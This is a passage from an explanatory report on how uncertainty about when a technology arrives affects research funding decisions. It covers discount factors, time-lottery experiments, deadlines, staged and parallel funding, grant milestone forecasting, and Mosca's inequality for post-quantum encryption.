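| Constant hazard of 5% a year | 0.625 |

(For a constant hazard $h$ and a discount rate $r$, the average factor is $h/(h+r)$, here 0.05/0.08.)

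These differences are large enough to change how a funder ranks two options. Suppose a grant would bring a technology worth $1 billion a year forward by one year, and the same money spent on malaria nets would produce $560 million of benefits now. For simplicity, count the extra year's benefit as a single payment on the arrival date. If the technology is certain to arrive in year 20, the grant is worth $549 million, which is less than the nets. If it is equally likely to arrive in year 10 or year 30, the grant is worth $574 million, which is more than the nets.

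Still, the uncertain date adds only 5% to the value in this example, and the constant hazard adds 14%. At a discount rate of 1%, even the constant hazard adds less than 2%. A funder whose estimate of the yearly benefit could be wrong by a factor of ten, as with fusion, should improve that estimate first.

For distant technologies the effect can be much bigger. The elapsed-time formula gave fusion a median wait of 70 years and an infinite mean wait. Discounting from the mean would make fusion worthless, and discounting from the median gives a factor of 0.12. The correct method is to average the discount factor over all possible arrival dates, which gives 0.27, the same as if fusion were certain to arrive in year 44. Nearly two thirds of that value comes from the 22% chance that fusion arrives in the first 20 years.

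The chance of early arrival therefore affects the value of funding more than the median date does. The estimate built from three sub-problems, with an allowance for undiscovered ones, has an earlier median (63 years) than the estimate based on elapsed time, but only a 6% chance of arrival within 20 years. Its average discount factor is 0.20, about a quarter lower than the other estimate's, so comparing the two by their medians would rank them in the wrong order.

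Averaging discount factors also works when a technology may never arrive, a possibility that left the mean wait undefined. Never arriving has a discount factor of zero, so a 20% chance of it lowers the average factor under a constant hazard from 0.625 to 0.5.

*Decision making when things are only a matter of time* (Ebert, 2020) extends the net present value rule, which accepts a project if its discounted benefits exceed its discounted costs, to uncertain dates. It also shows that details of the discount curve beyond its convexity determine which kinds of uncertainty a person should prefer. For example, suppose one technology has an 80% chance of arriving in year 25 and a 20% chance of arriving immediately, while another has an 80% chance of arriving in year 15 and a 20% chance of arriving in year 40. Both have a mean arrival time of 20 years and the same variance. At a 3% discount rate,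 a benefit of 1 on arrival is worth 0.578 today for the technology with a small chance of arriving very early, and 0.570 for the one with a small chance of arriving very late.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful events. If the mean wait for a disaster is 20 years, uncertainty about the date raises the present value of the damage, and therefore the amount worth spending to prevent it.

### Widening a forecast around its median

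Forecasters often widen a range by ratios, for example by saying that a 20-year wait could be half or twice as long. This leaves the median unchanged but makes the mean later, because doubling the wait adds 20 years and halving it removes only 10. If the technology is equally likely to arrive in year 10 or year 40, half the probability still lies on each side of year 20, but the mean is year 25. The average discount factor is 0.521, lower than the 0.549 for an arrival known to be in year 20. In the earlier comparison, the grant would be worth $521 million and the nets would again be the better choice.

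Widening the range of dates by equal ratios on both sides of the median can also raise the value, if the median is far enough away. At a 3% discount rate, a certain arrival in year 60 has a discount factor of 0.165, while an even chance of year 30 or year 120 averages 0.217. At this rate, such widening always lowers the value if the median is less than about 23 years away, and always raises it if the median is more than about 33 years away. For medians in between, moderate widening lowers the value and extreme widening raises it.

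The 23-year threshold comes from imagining an extremely wide range. Half the probability then belongs to dates so close that they are barely discounted, and the other half to dates so distant that they are worth almost nothing, so the average factor approaches 0.5. A certain date has a factor above 0.5 only if it is less than about 23 years away. (The exact thresholds are $\ln 2/r$ and $1/r$, so at a 1% discount rate they move out to about 69 and 100 years.)

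The same forecast can look better or worse depending on which certain date it is compared with. A constant 5% annual hazard is worth more than a certain arrival at its mean, year 20, but less than a certain arrival at its median, around year 14, which has a discount factor of 0.66. A forecaster who widens a range to correct for overconfidence should therefore tell the funder how this affected the mean.

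### When the yearly benefit changes over time

So far we have assumed that a year of the technology's use is worth the same whenever it comes. But a treatment may help more people each year as the population grows, and a source of power may be worth more in a larger economy. If the yearly benefit grows by 1% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the present value of a year's use falls by only 2% for each year of delay. The even chance of arrival in year 10 or year 30 is then worth 2% more than certain arrival in year 20, instead of 5% more.

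If the benefit grows at 3% a year, the same as the discount rate, growth and discounting cancel. A year of the technology then has the same present value in year 10, 20 or 30, so the curve is flat and neither the mean date nor the spread affects the value of a one-year speed-up. Cotton-Barratt's speed-up formula is based on this assumption. The benefit has to grow with calendar time, as it would with a growing population, and not through gradual adoption after the technology arrives.

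Even then, the spread of dates can affect how much a dollar speeds up the solution. If a field's spending grows by 5% a year, a dollar spent today produces less speed-up the later the solution comes. If the solution is certain to come in year 20, the dollar produces 38% of the speed-up it would produce if the solution came now. If the solution is equally likely to come in year 10 or year 30, the dollar produces 42% on average.

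The extra yearly benefit of fusion might also shrink as solar power and batteries improve. If it fell by 3% a year, the effect would be the same as raising the discount rate from 3% to 6%. The uncertain date would then be worth 19% more than the certain one.

### People often prefer a certain date

Economists call a fixed prize with a random date a time lottery. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) gives investment in research with an unknown completion date as an example. The standard model, expected discounted utility, averages discounted benefits as above and predicts that people will always choose the more uncertain of two dates with the same mean.

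*Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested this with real payments and reports that almost all subjects violated the prediction at least once. This is a much weaker finding than nearly everyone preferring certainty. An earlier version, *Time Lotteries* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018), gives the details. The researchers asked 196 people to make five choices, each between two options for when they would receive the same sum, and paid them according to one choice picked at random. The first choice was between a payment in two weeks and a gamble with a 75% chance of payment in one week and a 25% chance in five weeks, so the mean wait was two weeks for both options.

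| | Group with delays of up to 12 weeks | Group with delays of up to 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the certain date on the first question | 66% | 56% |
| Choices of the less uncertain date, all questions | 61% | 48% |
| Always chose the less uncertain date | 12% | 3% |
| Always chose the more uncertain date | 3% | 10% |

Most people preferred the certain date on the first question. Most choices in the long-delay group went against the standard model, while slightly more than half of those in the short-delay group agreed with it. Both groups answered the same first question, so the ten-point gap between them on that question is probably chance. People who disliked ordinary gambles over money were more likely to prefer the less uncertain date. The standard model doesn't explain this link, because attitudes to money risk don't affect the value of an uncertain date in that model.

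The share of people who prefer the less uncertain date depends a lot on the question. It ranges from 37% to 73% across Berman and Kirstein's individual results. In an older experiment that asked 55 students about hypothetical payments, it ranged from 22% to 75% when the payment was a gain. Ebert (2021) found the usual dislike of risk when the amount of money was uncertain, but substantial differences between people when the delay was uncertain. Studies of many species have found that animals looking for food more consistently prefer the uncertain delay.

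### Should a funder share the preference?

Preferring a certain date can be rational. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows that a person can discount known dates at a steady rate, stick to their plans as time passes, and still dislike uncertainty about dates. It also shows that a consistent person can like this uncertainty in some choices and dislike it in others, as 85% of the long-delay group did. For instance, someone might choose $1,000 tomorrow over a 99% chance of getting it today and a 1% chance of waiting 100 days, to avoid the risk of a long wait. The same person might choose a 1% chance of getting it today and a 99% chance of waiting 100 days over a certain $1,000 in 99 days, because the certain option also means a long wait.

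However, a funder who wants to do the most good for other people should mostly not share this preference for predictable dates. The average discount factor already accounts for the benefits from every possible arrival date. Marking a project down further for having an uncertain date would give up some of the expected benefit to make the date more predictable, and the people who would have benefited have no obvious reason to want that.

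Mu and colleagues consider how a public agency should choose research projects when its members discount the future at different rates. If the members all follow the standard model, they prefer the more uncertain of two dates with the same mean, so an agency that respects unanimous opinions has to prefer it too. Mu and colleagues propose asking each member which certain date would be as good as the uncertain one, and averaging the answers. For the constant 5% hazard, a member with a 1% discount rate would say year 18 and a member with a 5% rate would say year 14. With equal weights, the agency would treat the technology as arriving in year 16, four years before its mean date.

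Disliking uncertain dates can also conflict with wanting larger benefits sooner. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a project pays off in year 10 or year 30, and the funder can choose which date goes with a large benefit and which with a small one. It seems obvious that the large benefit should go with year 10. DeJarnette and colleagues call this principle stochastic impatience. They prove that in a very broad class of models, anyone who prefers the less uncertain date even once must violate the principle in some other choice. They found a way to keep both the preference and the principle, but it relaxes one of the standard rules of expected utility for risks that span several periods.

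A funder might reasonably be indifferent to the spread when one project has to finish before the next can start. Berman and Kirstein propose that people judge a time lottery by how fast their wealth would grow if they repeated it indefinitely. A laboratory that can work on only one problem at a time will average about five solved problems per century, whether each takes exactly 20 years or is equally likely to take 10 or 30. If the funder cares only about how many problems are solved in the long run, only the mean time per problem matters. Berman and Kirstein argue that their model fits the experiments better than the standard one, since people were split between the two options overall. But indifference alone doesn't explain why 73% chose the less uncertain date on one question.

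Uncertain dates can also add costs. For example, a grid operator might have to pay to keep an old power station ready in case a fusion plant is late. These costs vary a lot between projects, so the funder should estimate and subtract them for each one instead of marking down every project whose date is uncertain.

### When a solution has to come by a deadline

A vaccine for a fast-moving epidemic is worth much less after most people have caught the disease. For a problem with a deadline like this, whether the solution arrives in time matters more than the discount curve. If the deadline is year 25, a technology certain to arrive in year 20 will meet it, while one equally likely to arrive in year 10 or year 30 has a 50% chance. If the deadline is year 15, the first technology will miss it, while the second still has a 50% chance of meeting it.

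A funder also needs to know how much extra effort would change that chance. Moorhouse (2024), in *beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, argues that people tend to overestimate this effect when a problem is all-or-nothing, meaning that 99% of a solution is worth very little. They may hear that the world is likely to fall just short of a solution and treat that estimate of difficulty as exact, so a little more work seems to secure the solution's whole value.

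Suppose others will put in a total of 100 units of effort by the deadline. If the problem is known to need 105 units, another 10 units would raise the chance of success from 0% to 100%. Nobody knows the difficulty of an unsolved problem that precisely, so Moorhouse gives it a log-uniform distribution between a lower bound $x$ and an upper bound $y$. If extra effort raises the total from $z_0$ to $z_1$, and both lie between the bounds, the chance of success rises by

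$$\frac{\log(z_1/z_0)}{\log(y/x)}$$

The distribution's spread appears only in the denominator. If difficulty lies between 50 and 200 units, 10 more units add 6.9 percentage points to the chance of success. If it lies between 10 and 1,000, they add 2.1 points. The median difficulty is 100 units in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the wider range.

If a solution in time is worth $100 billion and the extra effort costs $1 billion, widening the range of dates lowers the expected benefit from $6.9 billion to $2.1 billion. A rival project that returns $4 billion for the same money would become the better choice, but the extra effort would still be worth more than it costs. Moorhouse recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that your contribution probably won't be decisive while recognising that a small chance that it will be can still justify it.

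Cotton-Barratt replied that an exact or narrow estimate can also make extra effort look less valuable than it is. If people believe that the problem needs between 150 and 300 units, raising the total from 100 to 110 seems useless. Admitting that the problem might be easier gives the extra effort some chance of being decisive. Moorhouse agreed. The table widens that range by equal ratios, which keeps the median at about 212 units:

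| Range of difficulty | Chance that others succeed with 100 units | Added by 10 more units |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 300 | 0% | 0 points |
| 100 to 450 | 0% | 6.3 points |
| 50 to 900 | 24% | 3.3 points |
| 10 to 4,500 | 38% | 1.6 points |

As the range widens, the value of the extra effort rises from zero, peaks when the range just reaches 100 units, and then falls as the probability spreads over more possible difficulties. Widening the range also makes the extra effort more valuable when the problem looks too easy, as when people think it needs between 40 and 80 units and expect others to solve it without help.

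Moorhouse and Cotton-Barratt therefore start from different estimates. Widening the range makes extra effort less valuable if the narrow estimate implied that the effort would probably be decisive, and more valuable if the narrow estimate ruled that out. Applicants for funding often claim that their projects are just short of success, so Moorhouse's warning probably applies to them more often than Cotton-Barratt's point, which matters more for problems funders have dismissed as hopeless.

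The same reasoning applies to a funder working alone with a fixed budget. Moorhouse compares a project whose known cost is just within the budget with one that has the same expected cost but much more uncertainty, and recommends the first. If the known cost were just above the budget, the uncertain project would be the only one with any chance of success.

### When the deadline is uncertain too

Cotton-Barratt also told Moorhouse that extra effort usually just makes a solution arrive sooner, even on an all-or-nothing problem. The main exception is when there is a deadline, but this exception is weaker when nobody knows when the deadline will be.

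Suppose a solution is due after 15 years and extra funding would bring it forward to 14. If the deadline is certain to fall after 14.5 years, the solution will be in time only with the funding. If it is certain to fall after 20 years, the solution will be in time either way, so the funding adds nothing. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 10 and 30 years, the funding raises the chance of being in time by 5 percentage points. Any other one-year speed-up within that period would raise it by the same amount, so each year gained is equally valuable.

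If the deadline has a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance that it hasn't passed by year $t$ is $e^{-0.05t}$. This is the same formula as a discount factor at 5%, so the earlier results apply. A solution certain to come in year 20 has a 37% chance of being in time, compared with 41% for one equally likely to come in year 10 or year 30. More uncertainty about the solution date now raises the chance of being in time, as long as the mean stays the same.

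Research on keeping advanced AI under human control is a deadline problem of this kind, since it may have to succeed before such AI exists. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast for when such AI will arrive fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Ord argues that, because experts still disagree, people should spread their probability over a broad range of dates instead of choosing a "short" or "long" one.

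Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each possible date by its probability and by how much the money would achieve if that date were right. Suppose a grant would raise the chance of having a solution ready by 0.5 percentage points if the AI arrives in 3 years, by 2 points if it arrives in 10, and by 1 point if it arrives in 25, because by then others would have had time to do much of the work. If the probabilities of those dates are 30%, 40% and 30%, the grant adds 1.25 points on average. A funder who considered only the middle date would expect 2 points.

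Multiplying the average value of success by the average chance of success would also be a mistake. Moorhouse imagines a coin toss between two puzzles, one with a $1,000 prize that is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and one with a $1 prize that almost anyone can solve. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about 50%, so multiplying them values an hour's work at $250. The work is actually worth about $1, because the large prize only comes with the practically impossible puzzle. An estimate of a grant's value could have the same problem if a solution would be most valuable when the deadline is very close, which is also when the grant is least likely to produce one in time.

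### Which way the effect goes

The table uses a 3% discount rate where one is needed. It does not include the value of waiting for more information before committing the money.

| Type of benefit | What stays fixed as the spread widens | Effect of more spread on the value of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Steady yearly benefit from arrival onward | Mean date | Raises it |
| Steady yearly benefit from arrival onward | Median date, less than about 23 years away | Lowers it, if the range widens by equal ratios |
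| Steady yearly benefit from arrival onward | Median date, more than about 33 years away | Raises it, if the range widens by equal ratios |
| Yearly benefit that grows at the discount rate | Mean date | None on the value of a year's speed-up, but today's dollar buys more speed-up on average if the field's spending is growing |
| All-or-nothing, known deadline | Median difficulty, close to the effort others will make | Lowers it |
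| All-or-nothing, known deadline | Median difficulty, far above or below the effort others will make | Raises it from zero at first, then lowers it |
| All-or-nothing, deadline with a constant hazard | Mean date of the solution | Raises it |

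## Funding in stages and choosing which sub-problem to fund

So far this report has assumed that the funder decides only once whether to pay. Most funders can instead pay for one piece of work, see how it turns out, and then decide whether to pay for the next. Whether researchers solve a sub-problem or fail to, the result reduces the uncertainty, so later decisions are better informed than the first.

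Suppose a technology would be worth 400 and needs solutions to two sub-problems. Work on A costs 10 and succeeds 20% of the time. Work on B costs 50 and succeeds 90% of the time. If the two are independent, both succeed 18% of the time, so the expected payoff is 72 whatever the order of the work. Only the expected cost changes:

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B only if A succeeds | 20 | 52 |
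| B first, then A only if B succeeds | 59 | 13 |
| Both at once | 60 | 12 |

Trying A first works best because A fails four times out of five, and the funder then loses only 10 and saves the 50 that B would cost. Starting with B is only slightly better than paying for both at once, because B usually succeeds and the funder then has to pay for A too.

The order can also determine whether the technology is worth funding. If the technology were worth only 200, paying for both at once would lose 24 on average, but trying A first would still gain 16.

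### Which sub-problem to try first

If $c$ is the cost of each sub-problem and $p$ its chance of success, trying A first costs $c_A+p_Ac_B$ on average, and trying B first costs $c_B+p_Bc_A$. The first amount is smaller when

$$\frac{c_A}{1-p_A}<\frac{c_B}{1-p_B}$$

So when a technology needs every sub-problem solved, the funder should fund them in order of cost divided by the chance of failure, lowest first. Here the ratios are 12.5 for A and 500 for B. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), researchers in several fields discovered this rule independently in the 1960s.

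If solving any one sub-problem is enough, the funder should instead rank them by cost divided by the chance of success, lowest first, as the review *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) explains. A would still come first, but only narrowly, with a ratio of 50 against 56 for B.

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with the tasks that provide the most information per unit of time. Many people start with what they already know how to do, but Steinhardt argues that working from easiest to hardest is often counterproductive. An easy task can still come first if it is quick enough, because the order depends on how long each task takes as well as its chance of failure.

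Both ordering rules assume that the sub-problems are independent. When they aren't, finding the best order is NP-complete, which roughly means that the calculation can become unmanageable as the list grows. A funder with three sub-problems can compare all six orders. If the sub-problems share a cause, such as whether the basic approach is sound, it often makes sense to start with a cheap test of that cause.

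The same arithmetic gives the value of a preliminary study. A study that showed for certain whether A will succeed would save the funder 10 in the 80% of cases where A fails, so it is worth up to 8. An equally reliable study of B is worth only 2, because B rarely fails. A study is worth nothing if its result couldn't change the funder's next decision.

### What the option to stop is worth

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when to continue a project that pays nothing until it is complete but can stop at any point. Let $C$ be the expected cost of finishing from here, $\mu$ the current estimate of the final benefit, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that estimate. The funder should continue as long as

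$$C\le\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y\mid Y\ge\mu\,\right]$$

where $Y$ is a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The formula has no simple intuitive explanation, but its results are easy to read. If finishing the project would cost 100, the lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing is:

| Standard deviation of the final benefit | Lowest expected benefit worth continuing for |
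|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | about 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

With no uncertainty, the benefit has to cover the cost, as in an ordinary investment. The more uncertain the benefit is, the lower the estimate can be with the next stage still worth funding. In the last row, the funder expects finishing the project to do harm, even before counting the cost, but should still pay for the next stage. The funder will stop if the news is bad, so only the good outcomes matter, and greater uncertainty makes very good outcomes more likely.

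This result depends on how fast the uncertainty shrinks. Roberts and Weitzman assumed that it falls in proportion to the remaining cost, so a project that is half paid for is half as uncertain as it was at the start. If the funder learns nothing until the last stage, the option to stop is worth much less.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the model to a US plan for making liquid fuel from coal. Cost estimates in 1980 ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. The main calculation assumed $10 billion of development subsidies and an eventual industry producing a million barrels a day. Committing the whole sum in advance would make sense only if people expected the fuel to be about $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil. If the government could stop along the way, the plan was worth continuing even if they expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more.

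Weitzman and colleagues therefore objected to the debate over whether to launch a "crash program". They thought the government should ask only whether the fuel seemed promising enough to justify another look. They also suspected that three or four chances to stop would provide nearly all the benefit of continuous review, which matters because reviews take up researchers' time.

The case for public money was that a company building the first plant would pay for information that the whole industry could use. If the fuel proved cheap, competitors would build their own plants, so the company might decide not to build even when the information was worth more than the plant cost.

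### Learning by spending and learning by waiting

Uncertainty isn't always a reason to start a project. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) distinguishes uncertainty that only doing the work can resolve from uncertainty that resolves whether or not anyone does it.

In Pindyck's example of the first kind, a project worth 2.8 needs an initial investment of 1. There is a 50% chance that this completes the project. Otherwise, completing it costs another 4. The expected cost of completion is therefore 3, so a funder who commits to finishing the project loses 0.2 on average. A funder who gives up if the second stage turns out to be necessary gains $0.5\times2.8-1=0.4$ on average. Waiting would not help, because the only way to find out whether the second stage is necessary is to pay for the first.

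In the other example, a project worth 3.2 costs 3 today. Next year the cost will be either 2 or 4, with equal probability, whatever the funder does. Starting now gains 0.2. Waiting a year and going ahead only if the cost has fallen gains 0.6 on average. The funder should wait unless the delay itself costs more than 0.4.

Fusion involves both kinds of uncertainty. Only radiation tests can show whether a wall material lasts, but the future prices of solar power and batteries will become clearer whether or not anyone funds fusion. A funder therefore has reason to start the wall tests now and wait for clearer prices before deciding whether to fund an expensive plant.

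The pace of AI progress is mostly the second kind of uncertainty for someone funding another field. Suppose a piece of research costs 50 today, and AI has an even chance of cutting this to 5 within three years. Waiting saves 22.5 on average, ignoring discounting. But if the research would bring forward a technology worth 20 a year, a three-year delay costs 60. A funder can also wait for other people to do the work, but if every funder waits, nobody learns anything.

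### Which sub-problem to speed up

Working on sub-problems one at a time saves money but delays the technology. In the opening example, funding A and B together costs 40 more on average than trying A first. Because the technology arrives only 18% of the time, arriving earlier would have to be worth at least 222, more than half the payoff, to justify that cost. If A had a 95% chance of success instead of 20%, funding both at once would cost only 2.5 more on average. Parallel work is therefore much better value once researchers have solved the sub-problems they were likely to fail at.

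When teams work on several necessary sub-problems in parallel, speeding one up helps only if it would otherwise be solved last. The value of saving a little time on a sub-problem is therefore the time saved multiplied by the chance that the sub-problem would be solved last.

Suppose two sub-problems have constant hazards and mean times of 5 and 20 years. Their hazards are 20% and 5% a year, so the first has a 20% chance of being solved last and the second has an 80% chance. Solving the first a year sooner brings the technology forward by about 0.2 years on average, and solving the second a year sooner brings it forward by about 0.8. (The exact figures are 0.18 and 0.78, because the other sub-problem sometimes holds up the technology for part of that year.) So the funder should choose the first only if speeding it up by a year costs less than a quarter as much as speeding up the second by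 a year.

Large grants change each sub-problem's chance of being solved last. Doubling the pace of work on the slower sub-problem reduces the expected wait for both from 21 years to 11.7, while doubling the pace on the quicker one reduces it only to 20.3. But doubling the pace on the slower one also raises the quicker one's chance of being solved last from 20% to 33%, so the funder should recalculate after each large grant.

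A Monte Carlo simulation can estimate these chances for more complicated networks. In the earlier simulation, sub-problem B held up construction in 33% of runs. Speeding up one of B's two alternative routes helps only when B holds up construction and that route is the faster one, which happens in about 17% of runs. If some sub-problems might be impossible to solve, only the runs in which the technology arrives should count.

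### Paying for parallel routes

A second route to the same result is worth paying for only if it might succeed sooner than the first. If both routes would take exactly 20 years, the second adds nothing. If each is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 30 years, funding both cuts the expected wait from 20 years to 16.7. If each has a constant hazard of 5% a year, funding both cuts the expected wait from 20 years to 10.

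With a constant hazard, adding the second route doesn't raise the expected total cost. One route takes 20 years of work on average, and two routes run in parallel take an average of 10 years each, which is also 20 years of work. This assumes that the routes are independent, that the second has no set-up costs, and that the funder stops paying for it as soon as the first succeeds.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, concluded that developing several approaches in parallel makes most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

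*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to an example from Nelson's later article of 1961. Each prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The last column below adds $1 million for each month until the aircraft is ready.

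| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are quicker and cheaper than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a poor design. Three are best if a month's delay costs $1 million. Scherer criticized Nelson for leaving out the plan in the last row, which costs least but takes longest. On these figures, that plan is best if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

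Funders can also combine the two approaches by trying a few routes at once and adding more if they fail. Scherer describes a case in which each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest schedule over six periods starts with 6 projects and rises to 17 in the last period, because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary. In other calculations, spreading projects over two periods instead of one raised profits substantially, but adding a third or fourth period made little difference.

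The wartime atomic bomb project shows why it can be risky to fund only the favourite approach. US authorities initially supported five ways of producing the material for the bomb, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. The apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later. The benefits of finishing sooner seemed enormous, so this case is weak evidence of how many approaches an ordinary research programme should fund.

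Fusion meets Nelson's first two conditions, but prototypes are cheap only in the early stages. A funder could reasonably pay for small tests of several wall materials at once, but building a second demonstration plant in case the first fails would be very expensive.

### Asking reviewers to forecast milestones

Funding in stages requires a probability for each stage, which grant reviews don't usually provide. In autumn 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, worked with Metaculus on a pilot that asked reviewers for these probabilities. Wu reports the results in *Predicting Progress*.

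The organisers chose five life science proposals and defined two milestones for each with the proposal's authors. Reviewers had to assume that each project would receive $50 million over five years. They estimated the chance of reaching each milestone before 2031, and predicted how a panel in 2032 would score its scientific and social impact. Each extra point on the ten-point impact scale represented a doubling. The organisers received 19 complete reviews, between three and six per proposal. The last column below is calculated from the average forecasts:

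| Proposal | First milestone | Second milestone | Second, if the team reaches the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 41% | 51% |
| 2 | 88% | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 34% | 50% |
| 4 | 72% | 47% | 65% |
| 5 (independent milestones) | 55% | 40% | 40% |

The organisers had asked for one milestone that a proposal's authors were confident of reaching and a more ambitious second one. Proposal 2's first milestone was the most achievable, which makes it a poor point for deciding whether to stop funding. Reaching it would raise the chance of reaching the second only from 36% to 41%, so the funder would have paid for the first stage and learned little. A funder planning to pay in stages should look for an early milestone that tests the riskiest part of the work.

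The pilot also combined probability with impact. Wu and Dworkin explain in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* that when the second milestone builds on the first, a proposal's expected value is the first milestone's value times its probability, plus the second milestone's extra value times its probability. Using the average scores, proposal 2 has a little over half the expected impact of proposal 1, even though its first milestone is more likely to be reached.

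Most reviewers liked judging whether a project would work separately from whether it would matter. But the pilot is weak evidence that the method improves funding decisions, because it had no control group and the proposals were so short that some reviewers felt they were guessing. The milestone forecasts are also conditional on funding that the pilot couldn't provide, so nobody can score them unless the projects find money elsewhere.

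The organisers also assumed that nobody would reach the milestones without the grant. This assumption may be reasonable for projects that universities and companies neglect, but it would greatly overstate the value of funding a technology that is likely to arrive anyway. Wu and Dworkin recommend also asking for the chance of success without the grant. For a technology like fusion, reviewers would need to forecast the arrival date with and without the grant.

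### Stopping too early, or never

A stopping rule can end projects that would have succeeded later. If a sub-problem has a known hazard of 5% a year, a rule to stop after five years without success will end the project 78% of the time, even though the chance of success in the sixth year is the same as in the first. Failure is a reason to stop only if the funder learns something about the problem from it. In the earlier mix of easy and hard problems, ten years of failure cut the estimated yearly chance of success from 10.5% to about 3%, which could easily justify stopping.

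*Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews evidence that funders penalise slow or risky work. Unusually novel papers take longer than others to become highly cited. The US National Institutes of Health renewed grants between 4% and 9.5% less often when researchers took more risks in the first stage. Researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives longer grants and doesn't expect early results, produced more novel work, with more hits and more flops. But the institute also chooses its researchers differently, so the longer grants may not be the cause.

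This evidence doesn't show how many of the rejected projects would have succeeded. People mostly forget the slow failures but remember the slow successes, such as the research behind mRNA drugs, whose pioneers struggled to get support. Franzoni and Veugelers accept that staged funding suits projects that can start small, run quick tests or set clear milestones. They think such projects are the exception in the natural sciences, where much research needs expensive equipment from the start.

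Staged funding can also fail to stop a project that should be stopped. At each review, a funder ignores the money already spent and compares the expected benefit with the cost of finishing. Suppose the benefit is 100 and researchers say finishing will cost 60. The funder pays for a stage costing 30, and the researchers then say finishing will still cost 60. Each decision to continue looks sensible, but after four stages like this the funder has spent 120 on something worth 100. Weitzman and colleagues assume that cost estimates don't tend to rise or fall over time, which rules this out. A funder whose researchers' estimates usually rise should correct for that before deciding whether to continue.

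### Gaming the milestones

Milestones give researchers an incentive to meet the wording rather than the purpose. Several reviewers in the pilot noticed that researchers could technically achieve some of the milestones without doing what the organisers intended. Such loopholes make a milestone more likely to be achieved but less valuable. One milestone was to screen tens of thousands of genes and publish "promising new interactions". A reviewer suggested replacing it with five specific steps, including checking that the genes worked under test conditions.

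Milestones can also be too precise. Another proposal aimed to reduce antibiotic resistance by 90% in one strain of bacteria in a tank of fish. The milestone didn't specify the strain or the method, so researchers could switch if their first choice didn't work. A good milestone therefore specifies the result but not the method. Wu recommends that programme managers or reviewers define the milestone, with or without the applicants' help, because applicants working alone could choose one that is easy to claim they have met.

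Researchers may also prefer to work in a different order from the one that suits the funder. In the opening example, trying A first gives them 20 in funding on average, because the money usually stops after the first 10. Starting with B gives them 59. A research team that needs to pay salaries therefore has a good reason to propose B first, which costs the funder an extra 39 on average. The funder could offer to pay 5 towards the team's next project if A fails. This would cost 4 on average, and the funder's average net gain from starting with A would still be 48.

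## Preparing for a technology whose date is uncertain

Funders sometimes pay to prepare for a technology rather than to speed its arrival. Governments, for example, are paying to replace today's encryption before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break it. The need for this kind of spending depends much less on the median arrival date than on the chance that the technology arrives early.

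Preparation that takes 8 years will be late only if the technology arrives within 8 years, so the funder needs to know the probability of that, $F(8)$. The road tunnel and the technology with a 5% hazard rate in the first worked example both have a median of 14 years. An 8-year project to widen the roads to the tunnel will almost certainly finish in time, but an 8-year preparation for the technology has a 33% chance of being late.

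If extra money cuts the preparation from 8 years to 6, it helps only if the technology arrives between year 6 and year 8. The chance of this is $F(8)-F(6)$, which is about 7% for the technology and almost zero for the tunnel. An arrival in year 3, for example, would be too soon for either plan.

### Mosca's inequality

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Quantum computers use quantum mechanics to do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and a powerful enough one could factor these numbers. Nobody has disclosed such a machine, but spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. As MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* points out, upgrading the encryption later can't protect messages they have already copied.

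Mosca (2016), in *The quantum threat to cryptography*, gives a simple test of whether an organisation should worry:

$$x+y>z$$

- $x$ is the number of years the data must stay secret.
- $y$ is the number of years the organisation needs to migrate to new encryption.
- $z$ is the number of years until someone builds a large quantum computer or makes "any other relevant advance".

The organisation keeps sending messages under the old encryption until year $y$, and the last of them must stay secret until year $x+y$. If the machine arrives before then, in year $z$, someone could read messages that should still be secret. If $z$ is also earlier than $y$, the organisation will still depend on the old encryption when the machine arrives, and Mosca warns that there will be no quick fix.

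Since nobody knows $z$, we can treat it as a random variable with cumulative distribution function $F$. The chance that someone could read the last messages too early is then $F(x+y)$.

### What the experts expect

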